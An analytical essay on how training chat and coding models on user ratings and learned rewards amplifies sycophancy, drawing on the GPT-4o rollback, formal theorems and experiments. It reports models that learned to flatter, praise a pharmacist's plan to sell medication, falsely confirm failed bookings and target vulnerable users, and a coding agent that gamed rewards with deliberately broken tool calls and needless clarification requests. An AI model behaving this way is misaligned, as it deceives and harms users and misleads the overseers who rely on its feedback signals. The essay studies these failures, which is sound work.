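User approval therefore served both as a reward in training and as evidence for the launch. Suppose training raises the share of thumbs-up from 80% to 85% only by making answers more flattering. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up will show the same 5-point gain as if the answers had become more useful. Picking the most popular of several candidates adds to this pressure, much as selection did with Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommenders. The testers' doubts were a more independent check, but OpenAI had no number for them and gave them less weight.

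Users in the A/B test liked a model that the public then ridiculed. One possible reason is that the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not be typical. Another is that a compliment may be pleasant the first time and irritating by the tenth. OpenAI's April post leans towards the second explanation, saying that the company did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

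### Whether this was a self-reinforcing loop

The April update was probably part of a closed feedback loop. Users gave the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to answers from earlier versions of ChatGPT, and they would have rated different answers differently. The preferences between pairs of answers depended on earlier models in the same way.

There is much less evidence that the gain was above 1, with flattery in one version leading to more in the next. This could have happened in the two ways that recommenders can reinforce themselves. If ChatGPT seldom gave blunt answers, users had few chances to rate them, and the reward would contain little information about how much people valued them. Or people who got used to praise might have started to rate ordinary answers lower. OpenAI's posts mention neither effect. Users could also have tired of the praise and given more thumbs-down, so that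 the next round of training corrected the model. OpenAI was monitoring user feedback in the two days before it acted, so some of the reaction probably pushed in that direction.

Measuring the gain would require at least one more round of training. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, but it began withdrawing this one three days after completing the rollout, which left hardly any time for the update's answers to influence a successor. OpenAI doesn't say what it did with the ratings it collected on those days.

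The best evidence for a loop is that the chatbot seems to have been sycophantic before the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries and the Journal article in To Vima both describe the March version that OpenAI restored as sycophantic, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Flattery therefore seems to have increased over more than one update while OpenAI was training on users' preferences, as it would in a self-reinforcing loop.

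But re-anchoring, or harder optimisation of an unchanged reward, could have had the same effect. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI would need to score every update for sycophancy on the same prompts, and check whether people rate the same flattering answer more highly after months of using a flattering model. Neither post contains such a comparison.

The April update is better described as one-shot proxy misspecification than as a feedback loop. OpenAI changed the rewards and trained the model on them, and its explanation doesn't depend on users having changed. If it had bought an identical set of ratings from another company, the same training would have produced the same model. As in the 2016 warning, one part of the objective overwhelmed another, but this happened because engineers had added that part, whereas the ads in the 2016 example grew without anyone changing the objective.

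OpenAI may still have interrupted a self-reinforcing loop at an early stage. The company was repeatedly training on users' reactions, and the rollback prevented this version from shaping the next round. However, the update was withdrawn so quickly that it fits almost any theory about what would have happened next. The case is good evidence that training on user feedback can do harm in one round, but weak evidence about how much the effect would grow over several.

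A loop might also have run through OpenAI's decisions. According to the Journal article that Low reposted, GPT-4o's success with users led engineers to keep relying on user signals. Staff could follow GPT-4o's contribution to the number of daily users on internal dashboards, and the model topped LM Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers side by side. If a company gives user signals more weight because its numbers are good, and the extra weight produces better numbers, the weight could keep growing even if users' tastes stay the same. The Journal's sources say that engineers kept using the signals, but not that they increased the weight each time because of the results.

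### What OpenAI has done with ratings since

OpenAI kept using feedback but said in its April post that it planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help if people quickly tire of flattery, but it could also reward the model for changing what users like, as happened with Carroll and colleagues' long-term recommenders. Satisfaction is a better target than engagement, but it is unclear how OpenAI would measure it in a way that a model couldn't influence. In May the company also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and to treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

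OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published on 7 August with ChatGPT's next main model, describes a more direct remedy. OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

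These are large improvements, though OpenAI calls the figures from real users preliminary. It doesn't say whether the scorer used in training also graded the tests. If it did, the results could overstate the improvement, for the same reason that thumbs-up ratings were poor evidence for the April launch.

User signals also shape GPT-5's router, which decides whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model answers each question. OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals that include when users switch models and which responses they prefer. Because the router's choices affect what users can react to, this is a direct feedback loop. It can correct itself if users switch away from a bad choice.

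OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, which upset many users. According to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, a Reddit post accusing the company of a bait-and-switch got 10,000 upvotes. The poster said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days Altman promised to bring the model back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers.

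In this episode, unlike in the April case, people's attachment to one model influenced its successors. OpenAI (2026) says it heard from a subset of paying users who preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth, and that their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. This doesn't show that GPT-4o created the preference, because people who already liked a warm assistant may have chosen to stay with it. It also doesn't show that the later models flattered users more. OpenAI says it responded partly by letting people adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

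Commercial pressure to use ratings continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. In December Altman asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. The company also said it had adjusted its training to keep feedback signals from becoming too powerful, but it published no weights or results that outsiders could check.

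OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to software developers. It said publicly that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now had the qualities people missed. According to the Journal article in To Vima, that share could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and by then only subscribers paying at least $20 a month could select GPT-4o. People briefed on the decision said that OpenAI officials had also told internal meetings they had found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm.

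## How optimising a fixed reward amplifies agreement

GPT-4o seems to have become more flattering over several updates, but a self-reinforcing loop is only one possible explanation. Continued training on a fixed reward that slightly favours agreement can produce the same pattern, even if users' tastes stay the same and nobody collects new ratings. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens.

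The analysis covers prompts in which the user states or implies something false. For example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. An answer either agrees with the user or corrects them. A model's sycophancy is its average chance of agreeing across such prompts.

### How training reweights answers

In the usual training objective, $\beta$ is the price of moving away from the reference model. Let $\kappa = 1/\beta$. Shapira and colleagues call this the optimisation pressure (confusingly, they use the letter $\beta$ for it). The ideal policy, which is also the starting point of DPO, is then

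$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\kappa r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

The weight $e^{\kappa r}$ grows with an answer's reward, and $Z$ is the average weight over the reference model's answers.

Now let $g$ be any feature of an answer, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. Theorem 1 gives the change in the average of $g$ for a prompt:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\kappa r}\right).$$

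The proof starts from the new average of $g$, which is the old average of $g \times e^{\kappa r}$ divided by $Z$. Since $Z$ is the old average of $e^{\kappa r}$, subtracting the old average of $g$ leaves the covariance of $g$ and $e^{\kappa r}$ under the old distribution, divided by $Z$.

Agreement with a false belief therefore rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average weight than corrective ones. The formula has no term for truth, so accuracy matters only to the extent that the reward reflects it.

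If a share $p$ of the reference model's answers agree, and the average weights of agreeing and corrective answers are $m_1$ and $m_0$, the new share is

$$p' = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

In other words, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

### Five rounds on the same reward

Suppose 20% of a model's answers agree with a user's mistake and the other 80% correct it. All the agreeing answers earn one reward and all the corrections earn a lower one, and the gap multiplied by $\kappa$ is 0.5. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, from 0.25 to 0.41, which raises the share of agreeing answers from 20% to 29%.

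Training again from the original reference model gives 29% agreement again. If the developer instead uses each newly trained model as the reference for the next round, the odds of agreement are multiplied by 1.65 every round.

| Round | Share of agreeing answers | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | |
| 1 | 29.2% | 9.2 |
| 2 | 40.5% | 11.3 |
| 3 | 52.8% | 12.4 |
| 4 | 64.9% | 12.0 |
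| 5 | 75.3% | 10.4 |

After five rounds, three-quarters of the answers agree with the mistake. The reward stayed fixed, so this isn't a closed feedback loop. One round at five times the optimisation pressure would have had the same result.

The table does not show a self-reinforcing loop, though it could easily be mistaken for one because the increases get larger for three rounds and then level off. A test for loop gain could also mislead. If a second model started at 21% instead of 20%, its lead would grow from 1 point to 1.3 points after the first round, which looks like a gain of 1.3. But its odds of agreement would still be 1.06 times the first model's, as they were at the start. A better test is to score the same pair of answers with the reward from each round. Here the difference between the two scores would stay the same, whereas a loop running through the reward would change it.

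The KL penalty doesn't give much warning either. In this example, the KL divergence between one round's model and the next never exceeds about 0.03, but the divergence between the first model and the last is 0.71, about five times the sum of the per-round divergences.

The size of the change depends heavily on the starting share. Shapira and colleagues point out that the change is proportional to $p(1-p)$, so it almost vanishes if the reference model is confident of the right answer whatever the user believes. With the same reward gap, a model that agrees 1% of the time reaches only 1.6% after one round. But re-anchoring weakens this protection, and the share reaches 11% after five rounds.

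### Weak and strong optimisation

Real answers of the same kind earn different rewards, so it isn't always obvious which kind has the higher average weight. The question is simpler under weak optimisation. When $\kappa$ is small, $e^{\kappa r}$ is close to $1 + \kappa r$, so the change in agreement is roughly $\kappa$ times the covariance between agreement and the reward itself. By Theorem 2, if this covariance is positive, agreement rises at every pressure up to some limit. For a single prompt, the covariance is positive when agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than corrective ones. In the example above, this approximation gives a rise of 8 points, compared with the exact figure of 9.2.

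Under strong optimisation, a few answers with very high rewards can matter more than the average reward. In an invented example, every correction scores 1, nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.5. If a model starts at 20% agreement, a pressure of 0.2 lowers agreement to 19.3%, but a pressure of 1 raises it to 59%. A developer who tried light training first would be wrongly reassured. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which agreement rises under weak optimisation and falls under strong optimisation.

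### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without training the assistant any further. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the assistant writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the assistant's answers that score no higher than $y$. Theorem 3 says that the average of $g$ then changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(g,\, U^{N-1}\right).$$

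This result has the same form as Theorem 1, with a power of the answer's rank in place of the exponential weight. It describes the procedure exactly, whereas Theorem 1 assumes that training reaches the ideal policy.

Because only the ranking counts, a tiny gap in scores can have a large effect. If answers that agree with the user always score slightly higher than corrections, the final answer agrees whenever at least one of the $N$ candidates does. If each candidate has a 20% chance of agreeing, that happens 59% of the time for $N = 4$ and 97% of the time for $N = 16$, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.001. In practice the scores of agreeing answers and corrections overlap, so the effect is weaker.

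### How raters' bias enters the reward

When a reward model is trained on people's comparisons, the reward gap comes from the raters' preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two answers' rewards equals the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first. A gap of 0.5 therefore means that raters choose the agreeing answer about 62% of the time. If $\kappa$ is 1, that preference is enough to produce the whole table above.

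Shapira and colleagues define raters' bias on a prompt as the average of these log-odds over pairs of one agreeing and one corrective answer. Their proof of Theorem 4 establishes that if the raters' choices fit the formula used to train the reward model, the average reward gap equals this bias. The gap is therefore positive exactly when the bias is positive, which is the result the theorem states.

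The bias can be against agreement even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters then prefer agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09 because the tenth answer pulls them down. Weak optimisation would therefore slightly reduce agreement.

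Theorem 5 covers raters whose choices don't fit the formula. It says the reward gap is at least

$$B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where $B$ is the bias, $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting these mixed comparisons, and $\delta$ and $1-\delta$ are the limits within which all the preference probabilities lie. If those run from 10% to 90%, an average error of 2 percentage points costs 0.22, so a bias of 0.5 still guarantees a positive gap. An error of 5 points removes the guarantee. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case in which the bias is positive and the gap is negative.

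They suggest that a rater might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because the rater shares the user's mistake. Because of the second possibility, they conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as ChatGPT's users do when they give a thumbs-up. They haven't tested this.

### Whether raters favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a bias in Anthropic's data on which answers people find helpful. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive each answer was, and used the features to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature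 changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

That effect is small, but it could add up. If agreement raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56% and $\kappa$ were 1, a model's share of agreeing answers would rise from 20% to 24% after one round and to about 46% after five re-anchored rounds. This is an upper estimate because it leaves out the reward for truthfulness.

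Newer evidence suggests the bias is weaker and less consistent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly answers validated the user in three human preference datasets. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people preferred the more validating answer than the less validating one.

| Kind of claim by the user | Anthropic's data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
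|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Correct factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid claims about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three sets, the two answers were most often equally validating. Raters' preference for validation was often strongest where the user was right, which is reasonable, but a reward model could still learn from such data that agreement is good in general.

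The exception is Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers to their own questions. Its users strongly favoured answers that validated invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but it is weak evidence because the three sets also differ in their prompts, raters and instructions.

### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap directly. They took factual questions and added pressure by having the user suggest a wrong answer or challenge the assistant's first reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

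Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenge. Corrections scored higher on the other 60 to 70%, so weak optimisation should make a model less sycophantic there. The total effect depends on how many prompts fall in each group, how large the score gaps are, and how often the model agrees before optimisation.

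Because the two sets of answers came from different instructions, they may differ in style. If reward models give higher scores to an encouraging tone, some of the gap is due to tone, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for sentiment or length. At least one of the prompts also contains no false belief, since the user just asks the assistant its favourite colour and suggests blue.

To test whether the gaps predict behaviour, the researchers divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-$N$ sampling to a different model, using the same reward model. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. This is partly expected, because a reward model that scores agreement higher will tend to pick it. But the gaps came from answers that other models were instructed to write, and they still predicted the direction of the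 change in sycophancy for answers that this model wrote without such instructions.

There is less evidence on the effect of training itself. The same model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. This comparison covers only one pair of models and pools all the prompts, so it doesn't test whether the sign of the gap predicts the effect of training on a given prompt.

In a more controlled test, Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against an automated judge whose written instructions stayed fixed. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one set of instructions emphasised the value and another emphasised its opposite. Claude Opus, a larger language model, wrote the instructions from a request that didn't mention sycophancy, but the ones for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views". After 10 training steps, models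 trained on instructions that emphasised the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than models trained on the opposite instructions. This gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000.

The difference grew because optimisation against the same reward continued for longer, with no feedback loop involved. The difference was small, at 39.9% against 36.9%, even though the researchers had picked values likely to favour sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

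The theory predicts mixed results. Sharma and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 2 increasingly adjusted its feedback to the user's opinion and repeated users' mistakes during reinforcement learning. When they instead used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated users' mistakes less often.

The covariance also depends on how the reference model corrects mistakes. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared persuasive sycophantic answers to 266 misconceptions with two kinds of truthful answer. Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. Optimising the same reward could therefore make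 a model that gives bare corrections more sycophantic and one that explains its corrections less so.

### When the learned reward stops tracking its raters

A fixed reward can also fail even when raters are unbiased. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised answers against the smaller models. The large model's score, which stood for true quality, rose at first and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

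Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$N$ sampling, the true score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $d = a/2b$ and is back to zero at twice that distance, so going twice as far as the best point loses the entire gain. The researchers fitted the curve on up to 1,000 candidate answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, $b\,d$ becomes $b \log d$. There, the KL penalty worked much like stopping early: it limited how far training went without improving the true score at any given distance.

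Training the reward model on more comparisons increases the achievable gain, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that this gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons therefore increases it by at most about 12%. A developer who keeps the same reward model but repeatedly resets the KL reference to the latest model can easily move further than the reward model's data support.

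Replacing the reward model between rounds should reduce this kind of failure. Gao and colleagues calculate that covering the same distance in $k$ steps, each with a fresh reward model, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the true score, though they made simplifying assumptions and didn't test the result. In Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment, the gap between the learned reward and its target tended to shrink, which also supports this.

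Fresh comparisons wouldn't remove raters' bias, however. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the learned reward differs from the raters' preferences, and better data reduce the difference. In Shapira and colleagues' theory, the reward matches the raters' preferences exactly, and agreement rises because the raters favour it. More data from the same raters would only give a more precise estimate of that preference.

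### What the theory leaves out

The theorems assume that the reward model has unlimited data and that training reaches the best possible policy. Real training stops earlier and works with a model of limited capacity, so the formulas are a better guide to the direction of a change than to its size. The same is true of the five-round example, which also gives every answer of the same kind the same reward. Developers may use larger reward models than the public ones in the measurements, and those could be more or less biased. OpenAI, for instance, has not published the reward model behind the GPT-4o update.

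The definition of sycophancy is also narrow, covering only agreement with a false belief. It leaves out excessive praise for a mediocre poem, or encouragement of an impulsive decision that involves no factual error. Theorem 1 would apply to these as well, since $g$ can be any feature of an answer, but Shapira and colleagues did not measure how often reward models favour them.

Finally, the theory treats the raters' preferences as fixed. If people come to like agreement more because their assistant keeps agreeing with them, the reward gap grows each round, and five rounds would take the model past 75%.

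## Repeated training on users' reactions

When a company repeatedly trains an assistant on users' reactions and releases the result, each round of ratings comes from people who have been using the previous version. This cycle is the closest that chat assistants come to the advertising loop described in the 2016 warning. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update before a second round of training could reveal much, so evidence about the effects of many rounds has to come from simulations and from companies that retrain far more often.

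### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran the cycle with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta that had already had safety training. DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, but a user who clicks thumbs-up has usually seen only one answer. The researchers therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only a good or bad rating for each answer. KTO raises the probability of answers rated good and lowers that of answers rated bad.

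Each round had four steps:

1. The current model talks to a batch of simulated users.
2. A second language model, with instructions to take the user's point of view, rates the assistant's answers from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest play no part in training.
4. One pass of KTO on these examples produces the model for the next round.

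Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for four settings.

| Setting | Starting prompts | Situation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 76,800 | The user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | 12,800 | The user wants a ticket or reservation, but the booking tool always fails | To hide the failure or discourage the booking |
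| Advice on an action | 25,600 | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | 12,800 | The user asks about a political issue | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before this training, the model gave almost no harmful answers outside the advice setting, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful answers appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was considering selling medication from her pharmacy to raise money. The trained model called the plan clever, described it as a temporary loan and told her how to hide it.

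In the booking setting, users couldn't see the tool's error message and gave low ratings to answers that mentioned it. The model learned to say the booking had gone through. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Three models from Google's Gemma 2 family, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also gave many more harmful answers after the same kind of training. This is a little surprising because KTO is a simple method that doesn't search for clever strategies, and each model learned only from answers it happened to produce. Small differences in the ratings of ordinary answers were apparently enough to start the shift toward harmful ones.

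### How 2% of users can be enough

In those runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful answers. This is implausible for therapy, because many people who ask for help with an addiction want an honest reply. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. The assistant's notes described some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and others as independent. Only the first group gave high ratings for harmful encouragement.

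Even when the first group made up just 2% of users, the model learned to encourage their habits while giving the others appropriate advice. When two users told stories that were nearly identical except for these notes, the same model encouraged one and not the other.

A small group can have a large influence because training uses only the best- and worst-rated conversations. If the researchers ranked all the conversations together, and every conversation with a vulnerable user ranked in the top sixteenth, 2% of users would supply about a third of the positive examples. A company that trains only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has a similar problem, since people with strong feelings are probably more likely to rate a response.

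The model could learn to target gullible users without being told that they were gullible. In a further test with equal numbers in each group, the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue things, and the model learned to target the vulnerable group even faster. In another version, both groups opened their conversations with the same words, so only their later replies could reveal which group they belonged to. The model then gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others. Any lasting clue to a user's group is enough, and an assistant that remembers earlier conversations has many such clues.

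Standard tests mostly did not detect the change. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test, and the scores often barely moved, even for models trained only with vulnerable users. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores were no different from the original model's, because general tests contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful answers.

### Safeguards that helped little

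The researchers first tried mixing public safety datasets into every round. This had little effect on harmful answers in the therapy setting, even when the safety data made up three-quarters of the training examples. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on them would have been falsely reassured.

They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles, a five-point scale with a strict cut-off, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

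In the booking setting, filtering stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to spot. The researchers had told the filter that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive, but it still let many deceptive conversations through.

The therapy result is more worrying because the filter worked in this case. The conversations that passed were much less harmful than the model's average output, yet training on them still produced a model that regularly gave harmful answers. Mildly encouraging examples seem to have taught the model to be encouraging in general. A filter that judges each conversation separately can't easily prevent this.

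### Users whose tastes never change

This cycle is re-anchoring on a flawed reward, as in the five-round example, and mostly not a closed feedback loop. Each round starts from the previous round's model, and the simulated user's standards never change because it is a fixed model with fixed instructions.

The advice setting is a partial exception. After the assistant's first answer, a model estimates how likely the user is to go ahead with the harmful action. If the user does, the simulation makes the experience pleasant, and the user rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The advice therefore affects the reward through what the user experiences. But the effect ends with the conversation, because the next one starts with a new user.

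Williams and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They call the behaviour "feedback gaming" because the model exploits faults in how users give ratings, and they reserve "feedback tampering" for cases where the model lastingly changes users' values or preferences. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, which give the model more time to influence the user. Training became unstable, and the harm was not much greater than with one or two turns.

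The experiment included no real users, partly because deploying such models would be unethical. The researchers concede that it is unrealistic for the tool to fail every time and for harmful actions to turn out well. They argue that the 2% result makes up for much of this, since only a few people need to give such feedback for the model to learn to identify them. That argument seems right that the harm is possible, but how common it would be depends on how often real users reward harmful answers, a rate the simulation assumes.

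*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses three of the same settings and reports that a model's safety training can increase or reduce harmful behaviour, depending on how the environment is built. This fits the mixed results with safety data. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) places the 2024 experiment among a growing number of studies in which training on feedback, bad examples or biased users makes models manipulative or dishonest. It also lists newer remedies, such as a separate reward that targets deception. Like filtering, these require a way to recognise the behaviour.

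### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, runs the same cycle with real users and describes it on its website. It began with Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. To explain the method, they give a simple reward of 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

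$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so it pays to show a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated.

Cursor's method needs on-policy data, so the company has to release each new version to collect data for the next training step, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1%, so most of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that programmers would have rejected.

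This is a direct feedback loop, because Tab gets reactions only to the suggestions it shows. If it wrongly rates some kind of edit below 25%, the mistake can last, as it could with the ads that Bing's system underestimated. But the method keeps some randomness in what the model shows, which should correct some of these errors.

Cursor then applied the approach to Composer, its coding agent, which reads files, runs commands and edits code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses were 10.3% faster.

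These are the company's own figures, without sample sizes or margins of error. Composer's rewards come from users' reactions, including reactions to its edits. If the A/B test measures the same reactions, better results would be weak evidence of better code. The same problem applies to the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used for both training and launch decisions.

At five hours a round, Cursor could release more than 30 versions a week. A deviation that grew by only 1% with each version would double in about two weeks. A faster cycle amplifies errors sooner, but it also makes them easier to trace to their cause, since little else changes in two weeks.

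### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer often has to call a tool, such as one that reads a file. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. Jackson and colleagues found that Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was then not penalized for failing.

Discarding an example gives the model no reward, but it can still make the behaviour more common. Suppose that on some hard task Composer makes a real attempt 90% of the time, and always fails, and sends a broken call the other 10%. Training penalizes the failed attempts and discards the broken calls. If each round halves the odds of an attempt relative to a broken call, broken calls rise from 10% to 18%, then 31%, then 47%. The probabilities must add up to one, so making the penalized behaviour less likely makes the discarded behaviour more likely.

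This is also a direct feedback loop and a purer example than Tab, because the model's own outputs determined which of its failures entered the training data. As broken calls spread, the data would contain fewer failures on hard tasks, and Composer would appear to perform better than it did. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples, but it gives no figures for how fast they had spread, so outsiders cannot tell whether the loop's gain was above 1.

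In the second exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, because the reward did not penalise it for code it didn't write. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward made it stop asking. Jackson and colleagues say that the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

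A fixed reward that favoured caution, optimised over many rounds, would be enough to explain this behaviour without a loop through the training data. The booking assistant similarly learned, after filtering, to avoid the step that could earn a bad rating. In both cases each answer looked reasonable on its own, and the problem showed up only in how often the model gave it.

### Whether real users are harder to fool

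Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when training on real users but is also harder to get away with. In a simulated environment, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real programmers want working code and are "less forgiving", so their reactions expose each attempted exploit, much as a bug report would.

This argument has some merit, since programmers often find out quickly whether code works and have a reason to complain if it doesn't. *UserRL* (2025) provides some evidence that simulated users are poor stand-ins for people. In a guessing game, an agent built on the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 0.78 with real people and 0.61 with GPT-4o playing the user. The people treated the game as cooperative and gave fuller hints than the simulator did. But the game didn't test whether people were harder to deceive than the simulator.

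Cursor's argument also assumes that the reward "truly captures what users want", which it didn't in either of the company's own examples. A programmer might have been annoyed when Composer sent a broken call, but that annoyance never reached the training data. Cursor noticed that Composer was asking too many questions from the editing rate, not from a fall in the reward. Unforgiving users help only if their complaints enter the training data or the company also measures something other than the reward.

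People can also be fooled about code. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. A programmer who keeps an edit today may not find its fault until months later, but Cursor says it currently gets feedback within about an hour.

Personal advice is much harder to check, since nobody can run it to see if it works. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. When readers of a Reddit forum had judged a post's writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

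Cheng's team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The team had instructed the model to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the approving version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

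The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants in the same live experiment rated the approving version's answers 9% higher for quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They also trusted it more. Participants were about equally likely to mention objectivity with either version, and some called the approving one "fair" or "free from bias". Many therefore took its flattery for good advice instead of seeing through it.

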